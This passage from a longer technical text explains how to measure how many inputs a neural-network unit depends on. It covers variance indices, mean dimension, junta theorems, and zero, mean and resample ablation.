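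The same formula applies to variance if v(T) is the share of the variance that the inputs in T explain. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) calls the results Shapley–Owen effects. With only two inputs, they equal S₁₂, which is 1 for the product and 1/3 for the OR. With more inputs, they also include larger interactions. In y = x₁x₂x₃, with ±1 inputs, every Sᵢⱼ is 0, but each pair has a Shapley–Owen effect of 1/2. These effects are never negative for independent inputs, so a negative value is a sign of correlated inputs that carry the same information. Calculating the effects exactly requires a sum over exponentially many sets, so *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (2024) estimates them by sampling.

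### Mean dimension

The mean dimension, the sum of the total indices, is also the average number of inputs in an ANOVA term, weighted by variance. If S_u is the variance share of the term for a set of inputs u, and |u| is the number of inputs in the set, then

mean dimension = Σ |u| × S_u

The two definitions agree because each total index Tᵢ is the sum of S_u over all sets u that contain i, so adding up the total indices counts each S_u once for every member of u.

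The mean dimension is 2 for the product, 4/3 for the OR of two fair bits and 1.88 for the gated unit above.

The mean dimension measures the order of the interactions, not the number of inputs. A linear unit with 1,000 inputs that contribute equally has a total index of 0.001 for each input. These sum to a mean dimension of 1, which is lower than that of a product of two inputs. An AND of ten fair bits depends on all ten inputs but has a mean dimension of 5.0, because most of its variance is in terms with four to six inputs.

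A unit with a mean dimension close to 1 is nearly additive, meaning that it is close to a sum of functions of single inputs. Hoyt and Owen (2023) state in *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* that if the mean dimension is 1 + ε, some additive function explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the variance. This is because every interaction term involves at least two inputs, so each percentage point of variance in interactions raises the mean dimension by at least 0.01.

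### Effective dimension in two senses

Mean dimension grew out of effective dimension, an older idea from numerical integration. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods average a function over evenly spread points, and they tend to work well when the function is nearly a sum of terms that each depend on only a few variables. *An integrated quasi-Monte Carlo method for handling high dimensional problems with discontinuities* (2017) credits Caflisch and colleagues with proposing two notions of effective dimension in 1997, and Owen with proposing mean dimension in 2003.

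The effective dimension in the superposition sense is the smallest d such that terms with at most d inputs each account for 99% of the variance, so it describes how many inputs interact at once. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest d such that terms involving only the first d inputs on the list account for 99% of the variance.

| Unit | Inputs it depends on | Mean dimension | Superposition sense | Truncation sense |
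|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 1,000 equal inputs | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 990 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₁₀₀₀ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| AND of ten fair bits | 10 | 5.0 | 9 | 10 |

The truncation sense comes closest to a count of inputs, but only if the important inputs come first. *Quasi-Monte Carlo methods for lattice systems* (2013) notes that the order of the variables matters for this reason. A neuron's inputs have no natural order, but under the best order, the truncation dimension is the size of the smallest set of inputs that explains 99% of the variance.

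The superposition dimension changes abruptly at the 99% threshold. A unit has dimension 1 if additive terms account for 99.1% of its variance and pairs for the rest. If additive terms account for 98.9%, the dimension is 2, the same as for a pure product. The mean dimensions of these three units are 1.009, 1.011 and 2. Mean dimension varies continuously, so it can distinguish functions with equal superposition dimensions, as *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) also points out. It is also easier to estimate, because it requires only the total indices.

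### Interactions in an ordinary neuron

A neuron without a gate applies one nonlinearity to one weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a ridge function. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) proves that if the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the nonlinearity has a limited slope, the function's mean dimension stays bounded however many inputs it has.

If a ReLU neuron's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, redrawing xᵢ changes the pre-activation by an amount whose average square is 2wᵢ². A ReLU never enlarges a change, so half the average squared change in output is at most wᵢ². The sum over all inputs is then at most 1, so the mean dimension is at most 1 divided by the output's variance. With no bias, that variance is 0.34 and the limit is 2.9. The gradient bound from the previous section lowers the limit to 1.47, so an additive function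 explains at least 53% of such a neuron's variance.

Neurons that rarely fire can have stronger interactions. If the bias makes the ReLU fire on 2.3% of examples, the limit rises to about 4.0, and a neuron with thousands of equal weights comes close to it. An input then matters only when the other inputs have already brought the pre-activation near or above zero.

The limit disappears if the unit's output has a jump. For a unit that returns 1 when its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, Hoyt and Owen show that the mean dimension can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 25 with 768 equal weights, and much lower if a few weights dominate.

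### Measurements in trained networks

In 2020, Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of the handwritten-digit classifier mentioned earlier, a small convolutional network that correctly classified 98.5% of held-out images. Its 784 input pixels give more than 10²³⁶ possible terms, but they needed only 784 total indices to compute the mean dimension. To make the pixels independent, they drew each one separately, using 13 distributions that ranged from random black and white to the values the pixel takes in images of a particular digit.

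The network computes one score for each digit, and a final softmax step turns the ten scores into probabilities. The mean dimension of the scores was between 1.35 and 1.92 under all 13 distributions. Even at 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1% of the variance. After softmax, most mean dimensions were between 3 and 20, and the highest plausible one was 36. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products. Two other estimates, 936 and 4,109, exceed the highest possible value, 784. Both are for the probability of the digit 1, which hardly varied on those random images, so the calculation divided by a variance close to zero.

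The low scores are good evidence about how the network responds to independently drawn pixels, but weaker evidence about how it responds to real digits, because images made of such pixels look mostly like noise.

In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) examined where in a network the interactions arise by treating each neuron as a separate output and averaging the mean dimension over each layer. In a small network trained on a test function with three independent inputs, the first layer's average was 1.008 before the ReLU and 1.19 after it. A weighted sum of independent inputs has a mean dimension of exactly 1, so the nonlinearity accounts for the rise. An untrained network with 200 random inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU but only 1.05 with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that is almost linear near zero.

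They then compared networks trained to classify small colour photographs, each with 3,072 input values. The estimates were 2.97 for LeNet-5, which has only a few layers, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. Among ResNets, the estimate rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, and then changed little up to 152 layers. The estimate also rose during training, then levelled off.

These estimates are less secure than those for the small network. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so Hahn and colleagues re-expressed each image in principal components, which are uncorrelated but not independent. Some of their layer averages for LeNet-5 are as low as 0.79, although a true mean dimension cannot be below 1. The figures are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute values. They are also not comparable with the digit scores, because the output here, the negative logarithm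 of the probability given to the correct class, already includes softmax.

In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of correlation by feeding networks independent ±1 inputs, whatever data the networks had been trained on. As they made the networks wider, mean dimension rose to a peak at about the width where the network could just fit all its training examples, and then fell. The error on new examples peaked at about the same width. They found this in two-layer networks trained on digits and in ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

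In two-layer networks near the peak, a large fraction of the central pixels contributed strongly to the total influence, while fewer did in much narrower or wider networks. The order of the interactions and the number of important inputs rose together in this case, though neither implies the other.

### When to test pairs

Comparing the sum of the first-order indices with the sum of the total indices shows whether it is worth searching for interactions. It is better to start with the total indices because they are easier to estimate. If they add up to 1.02, interactions account for at most 2% of the variance, and there is little reason to test pairs of inputs.

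The total indices can sum to 2 because all of the variance comes from pairs, or because 90% is additive and 10% comes from interactions among eleven inputs. The first-order indices sum to 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Subtracting their sum from 1 gives the interactions' share of the variance. Dividing the difference between the total and first-order sums by that share gives the average number of inputs per interaction, which is 2/1 = 2 for the pairs and 1.1/0.1 = 11 for the larger interactions. With thousands of inputs, sampling noise from those with a negligible total index could badly inflate the first-order sum, so it helps to leave them out of it.

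The gap for a single input, Tᵢ − Sᵢ, is the variance share of all the interactions it takes part in. No interaction can be larger than the gap of any input in it, so only inputs with large gaps need testing. The 33,792 earlier neurons that feed a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small form 571 million pairs. If only 20 of those neurons have large gaps, 190 pairs remain to be tested.

To test a pair, one can redraw both inputs at once. Half the average squared change, divided by the output's variance, gives Tᵢⱼ, the share of all terms that involve at least one of the two. The share of terms that involve both is then

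Tᵢ + Tⱼ − Tᵢⱼ

This is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the product and 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 for the OR. Unlike Sᵢⱼ, it also detects interactions among more than two inputs. For example, it is 1 for every pair in y = x₁x₂x₃.

The same formula works for two groups of inputs. If the result is close to zero, no pair with one input from each group needs testing. If it is large, one can split the groups and repeat the test on the parts. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025), which applies variance indices to single neurons, also finds that grouping makes the analysis considerably easier.

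## Finding the smallest set of inputs that suffices

Redrawing a group of inputs together also measures how well the remaining inputs predict a unit's output. This leads to the most literal count, the ε-junta number, which is the size of the smallest set of inputs that predicts the unit's output with error at most ε. At ε = 0 it is the exact number of inputs the unit depends on, and it falls as ε rises. Feldman and Vondrák measure the error as a root-mean-square difference. Unless a theorem uses another measure, ε below is the share of the output's variance that the prediction leaves unexplained, because that share is easier to compare between units.

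### The best prediction from a given set

Suppose we know the inputs in a set J and nothing about the others. For all examples with the same values in J, we must predict the same number b. The average squared error on those examples is

average of (f − b)² = variance of f + (average of f − b)²

The variance does not depend on b, and the last term is zero when b is the average output. The best predictor from J is therefore the average of the output given the inputs in J, or E[f | x_J]. (If we scored predictions by absolute error, the median would be best.)

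Averaging the output over the omitted inputs can give a different result from setting those inputs to their averages. For y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) with independent ±1 inputs, the output at x₁ = 1 is 3 or 0, so its average, which is the best prediction from x₁, is 1.5. Setting x₂ to its average of 0 gives 1. The two methods agree for a pre-activation because it is a weighted sum of the inputs.

When the inputs are independent, averaging over the omitted ones removes every ANOVA term that involves any of them and leaves the other terms unchanged. The error is therefore the variance share of the terms that it removes:

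error(J) = Σ S_u, over all sets u that contain at least one input outside J

For the earlier unit ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), keeping only x₁ loses the x₂ term and the interaction, which together account for 33% of the variance. Keeping only x₂ loses 83%. The ε-junta number is therefore 2 when ε is below 33%, 1 when ε is at least 33% but below 100%, and 0 when ε reaches 100%, because a constant is then enough.

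We can measure error(J) by redrawing all the omitted inputs at once and calculating as we would for a total index, without having to find the best predictor. This takes two evaluations per example, no matter how many inputs J omits.

### Bounding the error with total indices

With thousands of inputs there are far too many sets to measure, but the total indices limit the error of all of them:

largest Tᵢ outside J ≤ error(J) ≤ sum of Tᵢ outside J

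The lower limit holds because omitting an input removes every term that involves it. The upper limit, which is the sum recommended earlier for dropping many weak inputs, holds because it includes every removed term at least once. If J omits a single input, the two limits are equal.

The upper limit equals the true error multiplied by the average number of omitted inputs in a lost term, with each term weighted by its variance. This average is 1 for a linear unit and often not much more for an ordinary neuron. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and many independent normal inputs, and the omitted inputs are a large number of weak ones that together hold 5% of the pre-activation's variance. The true error is then 6.8% of the output's variance, and the upper limit, which is the sum of the omitted inputs' total indices, is about 7.3%.

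The limits are much further apart for products. For y = x₁x₂…x₁₀ with ±1 inputs, omitting all ten inputs gives an upper limit of 1,000%, although no prediction error can exceed 100%.

The lower limit also gives a minimum for the count, because every sufficient set must contain every input whose total index exceeds ε. At a tolerance of 5%, this minimum is zero for a linear unit with 1,000 equal inputs, since none has an index above 0.1%. First-order indices give a higher minimum in this case. Omitting an input always loses its own term, so the error is at least the sum of the omitted inputs' first-order indices. At most 50 of the 1,000 inputs can therefore be omitted, and the count is at least 950.

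### A procedure for choosing the set

These limits suggest the following procedure:

1. Estimate the total index of every input and sort the inputs from largest to smallest.
2. Add inputs to J from the top of the list until the total indices of the rest sum to at most ε. J is now sufficient.
3. Try removing each input in J, starting with the weakest. Redraw everything outside the smaller set to measure its error, and keep the removal if the error is still at most ε.
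4. Measure the final set again on fresh examples, because a set that did well in many comparisons on one sample will tend to look better than it is.

For a linear unit with independent inputs, the result is exact. The error equals the sum of the variance shares of the omitted inputs, so no set of the same size has a smaller error than the set with the largest shares, and step 3 removes nothing.

The ranking is also exact for an ordinary neuron with independent normal inputs, whatever its nonlinearity. The error then depends only on how much of the pre-activation's variance J retains, and never rises as J retains more. Step 2 may keep a few too many inputs because the upper limit is slightly too high, but step 3 removes them.

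Interactions can make the procedure fail. Let the inputs be independent and ±1, and let

y = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃x₄ + x₅

The variance is 25, so the total indices are 64% for x₁, 16% each for x₂, x₃ and x₄, and 4% for x₅. If the tolerance is 20%, the smallest sufficient set is x₁ and x₂. Leaving out the product and x₅ leaves exactly 20% of the variance unexplained.

Whether the procedure finds this set depends on how it breaks the tie. If it adds x₁, x₂ and x₃, the remaining indices sum to 20% and it stops. Step 3 then drops x₃, which is useless without x₄, and leaves the correct set, x₁ and x₂. If it adds x₁, x₃ and x₄ instead, it also stops at 20%, but step 3 can't remove any single input. Dropping either x₃ or x₄ would raise the error to 36%, so the procedure returns three inputs when two are enough.

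A common alternative is to start with an empty set and repeatedly add whichever input reduces the error most. This does worse than ranking by total index when inputs are multiplied together. For y = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ and a tolerance of 10%, x₁ and x₂ are sufficient. But neither reduces the error alone, so the method adds x₃ first and ends up with all three inputs. Ranking by total index puts x₁ and x₂ first and selects only those two.

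The standard guarantee that this kind of greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value requires diminishing returns. Explained variance has increasing returns when the inputs are independent, because adding an input to the set J completes more interaction terms if J already contains their other members.

### What an exact search costs

Checking every set is impractical for units with many inputs. A last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small is fed by 33,792 earlier neurons, and there are about 5 × 10³⁸ ways to choose ten of them.

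No fast method is likely to find the smallest set for every function, even if we know all the ANOVA terms. For example, a graph with one vertex per input defines a function f, the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs that an edge connects. With ±1 inputs, a set J explains a share of the variance equal to the fraction of edges with both ends in J. Finding the k inputs that explain the most variance therefore means finding the k vertices with the most edges between them. A fast method that always did this could also tell whether the graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. This is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. An ordinary neuron has much more structure than these functions, as the case of normal inputs shows.

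The task is harder if we have only recorded examples and cannot redraw inputs. Feldman and Vondrák note that even when a Boolean function is an exact k-junta, finding its inputs from random examples in time n raised to a power that grows more slowly than k is "a notoriously hard open problem". The difficulty comes from functions like the product, where each input is correlated with the output only in combination with the others. Redrawing inputs avoids this difficulty because changing either factor visibly changes the output.

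The smallest sufficient set is easy to find, even from recorded examples, when the function is monotone, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. Each input always moves the output in the same direction, so its effects cannot cancel, and any input with an influence has a nonzero first-order index. The same argument covers functions that rise with some inputs and fall with others, as long as each input's direction is fixed. This includes ReLU neurons, where the sign of each weight fixes the direction. The argument does not cover gated units. It also does not cover GELU or Swish neurons, because their activation functions fall before they rise.

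For submodular functions, which have diminishing returns, Feldman and Vondrák screen the inputs before searching. They keep every input that has a large Fourier coefficient, either alone or in a pair, and then look for the best small set among those. If s inputs are enough for a root-mean-square error of ε/2, the screening keeps at most 32s²/ε candidates. This guarantee is weak in practice, because the limit is already 32,000 candidates when s = 10 and ε = 0.1.

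### When low total influence implies few inputs

One easily measured number that guaranteed a small set would save a lot of searching. For Boolean functions, total influence provides this guarantee to some extent. It is the sum of the bits' influences, or equivalently the average number of bits whose flip would change the output.

Ehud Friedgut proved the basic result in 1998. Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, state it as follows. If a Boolean function of independent fair bits has total influence I, then some function of at most

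2^(O(I/ε))

of the bits agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The O stands for a fixed multiple of I/ε. The bound does not mention the number of bits n, so a function of a million bits with low total influence is close to one that depends on a limited number of them.

The proof sorts the Fourier terms by size, using a cutoff d. Terms with more than d inputs have little variance, because total influence weights each term's variance by its number of inputs. When the outputs are ±1, the combined variance of these terms is at most I/d. Shorter terms that involve an input of very low influence are also negligible. Such an input rarely changes the output, and an inequality called hypercontractivity implies that a function that is rarely nonzero has little of its variance in short terms. The remaining terms involve only inputs whose influence exceeds some threshold δ, and at most I/δ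 inputs can exceed it. But the inequality weakens by a constant factor each time d grows by 1, so δ must be exponentially small in d, which makes the bound I/δ exponentially large.

This exponential growth is unavoidable for Boolean functions in general. The standard example is the tribes function, which divides the bits into blocks and returns 1 if at least one block is all 1s. With 1,024 blocks of ten bits, it has 10,240 inputs but a total influence of only 7.4. Someone who reads whole blocks must read about 76% of them to predict the output correctly 90% of the time.

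Diakonikolas and Servedio prove a far stronger bound for threshold units, which return 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Here

I² × (a fixed power of 1/ε)

inputs are enough. Their proof builds the small unit at random. Where no weight dominates, they repeatedly pick an input with probability proportional to the size of its weight and add the input, with the weight's sign, to a running sum. After enough picks this sum is nearly proportional to the original one, so the new unit makes mistakes only where the original sum is close to the threshold. They treat the few large weights of other units separately. The small unit keeps some of the original inputs but gives them new weights.

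They also show that some threshold units need on the order of I² + 1/ε² inputs, so the dependence on I cannot be improved. A majority vote has the highest total influence of any threshold unit. *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time* (O'Donnell and Servedio) puts it at about √(2n/π), or 25 for a thousand bits. I² is then proportional to n, so the bound allows the vote to depend on all its inputs. A majority vote of 1,000 bits does need about 905 of them to be right 90% of the time.

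### A unit with low total influence and many inputs

For a real-valued unit, it seems natural to replace total influence with total L2 influence, which equals the mean dimension times the output's variance. Friedgut's theorem then fails. Feldman and Vondrák credit the observation to O'Donnell and Servedio and prove it with a simple unit. Take n independent ±1 inputs and let

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/√n, clipped to lie between −1 and 1

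Flipping one input changes the unclipped sum by 2/√n, and clipping cannot increase the change. Half the change is at most 1/√n, so each L2 influence is at most 1/n and the total is at most 1, however large n is.

Yet no small set of inputs predicts this unit. Suppose we know half of the inputs and their sum is moderate. The sum of the other half varies just as much. With a probability that does not shrink as n grows, it is large enough to push the output to the opposite extreme from our prediction. Feldman and Vondrák conclude that the average error of any function of n/2 inputs stays above a fixed constant. For large n, the best such function leaves about 54% of the variance unexplained.

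Replacing the clipping with a hard threshold at zero, while keeping the same weights, completely changes the total L2 influence. The figures below are for 1,000 inputs.

| | Clipped sum | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How often flipping one input changes the output | about 68% | 2.5% |
| Size of the change | 0.06 | 2 |
| Total L2 influence | 0.68 | 25 |
| Total L1 influence | 22 | 25 |
| Inputs needed | about 960, for 5% unexplained variance | about 905, to be right 90% of the time |

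The hard threshold and the clipped sum both depend on nearly all their inputs, but only the hard threshold has a high total L2 influence. Flipping one input of the clipped sum changes its output slightly on most examples, and squaring makes these small changes tiny. The proof of Friedgut's theorem fails for the clipped sum for the same reason. It assumes that an input with low influence rarely changes the output, but in the clipped sum such an input often changes it by a small amount.

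The clipping only keeps the output in a fixed range. The linear unit in the previous section combined a thousand inputs and had a mean dimension of 1. The clipped sum shows that such cases can also occur when the output is bounded.

### Adding L1 influence to the bound

Total L1 influence is high for both units in the table, which suggests it as a remedy. A linear unit shows why this measure works. Let the inputs be independent with variance 1, scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, and let K be the sum of their absolute values. Suppose we drop every weight smaller than ε/K in absolute value. The squares of the dropped weights sum to less than (ε/K) × K = ε, so less than ε of the variance goes unexplained. Each remaining weight is at least ε/K in absolute value, and these absolute values sum to at most K, so at most K²/ε weights remain. K² is small when a few weights dominate.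 When all n weights are equal, K² is n and the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct because the unit depends equally on every input.

For real-valued functions of fair bits in general, Feldman and Vondrák prove that some function of at most

2^(O(I₂/ε²)) × I₁³/ε⁴

inputs comes within a root-mean-square error of ε, where I₁ and I₂ are the total L1 and L2 influences. For the clipped sum of 1,000 inputs, I₁³ alone is about 10,000, so the theorem no longer promises a small set.

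They also collect known results for several classes of functions with values between 0 and 1. In this table, ε is a root-mean-square error, and all entries omit constant factors.

| Class of functions | Inputs that some members need | Inputs that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Submodular | 1/ε² | (1/ε²) × log(1/ε) |
| Largest of several sums with non-negative weights | 2^(1/ε) | 2^(1/ε²) |
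| Total L1 influence below a constant | 2^(1/ε) | 2^(1/ε²) |
| Total L2 influence below a constant | proportional to n | n |

(In the exponential entries, the missing constants are in the exponent.)

The functions in the third row are called XOS functions. Their total L1 influence is at most 1, but they can still need very many inputs. For example, the tribes function can be changed to return the highest average of any block instead of checking for a block of all 1s. With 1,024 blocks of ten bits, the output is 1 in about 63% of cases and 0.9 in nearly all the others, and telling these apart requires examining most of the blocks. Low L1 influence therefore limits the number of inputs, but the limit can be in the thousands.

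### Monotone functions and continuous inputs

For monotone functions, the L1 influence of a bit is the difference between the average output when the bit is 1 and when it is 0, though some conventions halve this. *Influence as soft sparsity* uses this fact to estimate such functions from noisy recorded examples. If the unhalved influences sum to at most K and the output lies between 0 and 1, then 2^(O(K/ε)) inputs are enough for a mean squared error of ε. The method first selects the inputs with the largest estimated influences, then estimates only the low-degree Fourier terms in those inputs.

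The method's guaranteed error is proportional to K/√(log N), where N is the number of examples. Halving it requires quadrupling log N, for example by going from a thousand examples to a trillion. The paper also proves that, on the worst functions of this kind, no method's error can fall faster than K²/(log N)^(3/2). A better method may exist, but even its error would shrink only as a power of log N. A function can therefore be hard to learn even when a small set of inputs is known to exist and the inputs are easy to rank.

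Continuous inputs bring a new problem because a single input can carry a lot of information. An input's influence is the probability that changing it could change the output. In *Influences and decision trees*, Hatami constructs functions with outputs of 0 and 1 that have low total influence, but whose outputs can't be predicted accurately from any small set of inputs. In a small version, one input has 100 possible values, and its value determines which of 100 other inputs to consult. The output is 1 if the consulted input is in the upper half of its range. Each example uses only two inputs, and the total influence is at most 2, but predictions from any fixed set of 50 inputs are wrong on at least a quarter of examples.

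Hatami proves that any function with low total influence of this kind can be approximated well by a shallow decision tree, in which the values of the inputs already read determine which input is read next. So a few inputs are enough for a good approximation on each example, but they may differ between examples. For monotone functions, which cannot select inputs in this way, a small fixed set is enough.

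All of this depends on the definition of influence. Keller's earlier example, which returns 1 only if all n inputs exceed 1/n, is monotone, and the numerators of its total indices sum to only about 0.37. Yet explaining 95% of its variance requires about 97% of the inputs. Under Hatami's definition, the total influence is about 0.37n, which does not wrongly suggest that a few inputs suffice.

*An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (Bouyrie, 2017) restores a version of the theorem for real-valued functions of normal inputs. It uses the average absolute slope with respect to each input, which is the gradient counterpart of L1 influence. If the sum of these slopes does not depend on n, neither does the number of inputs needed for a given average error. For a linear unit, the sum is K, the sum of the absolute weights.

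Controlling an output can take far fewer inputs than predicting it. In Keller's example, setting any one input to 0 forces the output to 0. *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]^n via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) gives a short proof that every monotone 0/1 function of n independent uniform inputs has a set of at most Cn/(ε log n) inputs, for some constant C, that can force either a 0 or a 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani had proved this conjecture of Friedgut's earlier in 2026. Friedgut attributes the simplified proof to ChatGPT, to which he suggested the tools. The reduction is small at the size of a network. With 33,792 inputs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 96% of the inputs even if C is 1.

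### Applying the theorems to a trained unit

These theorems do not give usable counts for trained units, partly because their constants are large. With a total L1 influence of 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the explicit version of Feldman and Vondrák's bound allows 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs. The polynomial bounds are smaller, but they measure error against the full range of the output, which can be much wider than its usual variation.

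On independent fair bits, the submodular bound applies to every ReLU neuron, whatever its weights. Exchanging 0 and 1 for each bit with a negative weight makes all the weights positive. The neuron then has increasing returns, so subtracting its output from a constant gives a submodular function, and predicting one is the same as predicting the other. But the bound doesn't show that all such neurons are sparse in a useful sense, because the error it allows is a fraction of the output's range. With 1,000 ±1 inputs, equal weights of 1 and no bias, the output can reach 1,000, although its standard deviation is only about 18. An error of 5% of the range is 50, so a constant prediction meets that tolerance while capturing none of the neuron's variation.

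The inputs of a trained unit also differ from fair bits. Feldman and Vondrák extend their submodular bound to bits that are rarely 1, but the bound weakens as the bits become more unbalanced, and the bits must still be independent.

The counterexamples are more informative here than the bounds because a clipped sum is close to what a saturating neuron with evenly spread weights computes. A low total L2 influence or mean dimension in a trained network therefore doesn't show whether its units depend on ten inputs or ten thousand. Finding out requires testing particular sets of inputs, as Knittel and Pfister do by mean ablation. If a set passes, its size is an upper limit on the ε-junta number for the data and tolerance used, even if a greedy search found it. Failure shows only that the tested set is insufficient, unless the ranking used to choose it is known to be optimal.

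## Ablating inputs: zero, mean and resampled values

Mean ablation, which Knittel and Pfister use to test sets of inputs, is one of several ways to remove inputs from a unit. They all follow the same steps:

1. Choose which inputs to remove.
2. Choose a baseline, the value that replaces a removed input.
3. Recompute the unit's output, with baselines for the removed inputs and actual values for the others.
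4. Compare the result with the original output, for example by averaging the squared difference over many examples.

The baseline is 0 in zero ablation and the input's average in mean ablation. In resample ablation, it is the input's value on another randomly drawn example, so it varies between examples.

Removing inputs one at a time gives each a score, but testing whether a set of inputs is sufficient requires keeping that set and removing the rest. In the earlier linear unit with 1,000 equal inputs, mean-ablating any one input causes an error of 0.1% of the output's variance, while mean-ablating all but ten causes an error of 99%.

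Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write the keep-only test with a mask m, which is 1 for each component they keep and 0 for each one they remove. A component then takes the value

m × (actual value) + (1 − m) × (baseline)

This form also allows a search for the set by gradient descent. Mondorf and colleagues let each entry of the mask vary between 0 and 1, and minimise the mismatch with the full model's predictions plus a penalty on the sum of its entries. They gradually sharpen the entries towards 0 or 1 during training. They tested the search on four string operations that they had compiled into small transformers, so the correct neurons were known, and it found exactly those neurons. In general, the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

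### What each baseline measures

Suppose the inputs vary independently and we keep the set J. Let V be the variance the output still has, on average, once we know the inputs in J. Dividing V by the output's total variance gives the share of the variance that J leaves unexplained, which the previous section called error(J).

Resampling the omitted inputs is the same as redrawing them, so the average squared change in output is twice the unexplained variance:

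resample ablation error = 2V

Forgetting to halve this error makes sets look worse than they are. For example, a set that leaves 4% of the variance unexplained has a resample error of 8% and would wrongly fail a 5% tolerance. Another option is to resample m times for each example and average the m outputs before comparing. The error is then (1 + 1/m) × V, which is 1.1V for ten draws and approaches V as m grows.

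With a constant baseline c, the recomputed output f(x_J, c) depends only on the kept inputs. It is therefore one possible prediction from J, though not usually the best one, E[f | x_J]. Its error splits into two parts:

constant ablation error = V + average of (E[f | x_J] − f(x_J, c))²

The second part is never negative, so any constant baseline gives an error of at least V. A set that passes zero or mean ablation is therefore sufficient at that tolerance. However, the second part can make a smaller sufficient set fail, so the set that passes may be larger than necessary.

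The unit ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) from the previous section, with independent ±1 inputs, shows how these ablations differ. Its output has variance 1.5. We keep x₁ and ablate x₂.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average output given x₁ | 1.25 | 83% |
| x₂ replaced by its mean of 0 | 1.5 | 100% |
| x₂ replaced by 0.25 | 1.375 | 92% |
| x₂ resampled | 2.5 | 167% |

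Judging by mean ablation, x₁ is no better than a constant guess, although it explains 17% of the variance. Half the resample error correctly gives the unexplained share of the variance, 83%.

A pre-activation is a weighted sum, so under mean ablation the second part is zero and the error is exactly V, apart from any effect on the normalising divisor. Mean ablation therefore suits Knittel and Pfister's test, which compares pre-activations. When inputs are correlated, the identities no longer hold, and inputs that normally cancel each other out can get very large scores.

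The resample identity also requires replacements from the same distribution as the original inputs. Studies of language models often take them from a contrasting prompt instead, which brings in evidence for a different answer. Because of this, when Arora and colleagues ablated everything, one of their accuracy measures was 0 under patching from a contrasting prompt but about 0.5 in the tests they repeated with zeros. They rescaled the zero-ablation results so that both started from 0.

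### Is a constant supply an input or part of the bias?

In a linear unit, removing an input with weight w, mean μ and standard deviation σ causes these average squared errors:

zero ablation: w²(σ² + μ²)

mean ablation: w²σ²

If the weight is 1, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, zero ablation gives an error of 25.01 and mean ablation gives 0.01. Nearly all of the zero-ablation error comes from removing the mean, which is the same on every example. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the difference in the same way by splitting a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

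One reason to leave such an input out of the count is that it acts as a bias, like the near-constant inputs discussed earlier. It explains almost nothing about why the output is high on one example and low on another.

On the other hand, the unit may not work without the supply. Let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5)

where x₁ is standard normal and x₂ has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. With x₂ at its mean, the error is about 1.5% of the output's variance. With x₂ at zero, the unit practically never fires, and the error is 147%. Someone who wants to know which parts of the network must be present for this unit to work should count x₂. Another reason to count it is that an input may be constant only on the chosen data. If x₂ falls to 2 on some other kind of text, the unit will almost never fire there.

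Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give a clear case in which the type of ablation changes whether a connection appears necessary. Their example is a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known because a compiler produced its weights from a program. At each position in a string, the model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information the model uses from one connection to an attention head is the position of each token. The positions are the same in every string, so resampling from another string leaves this information intact, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so by that test the connection is necessary. Miller and colleagues conclude that one has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

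They make the same point about a language-model task in which the next word is always someone's name. They recommend zero ablation if the study should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one.

Zero is a natural baseline when the input is often 0 and that value means something is absent. This is true of ReLU neurons and most learned features, which are exactly 0 when inactive. Zero ablation then shows what the unit would do if the feature never occurred. A residual stream coordinate or an attention head's output has no such inactive state, so zero is an arbitrary value for it. If an input's mean is 0, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same.

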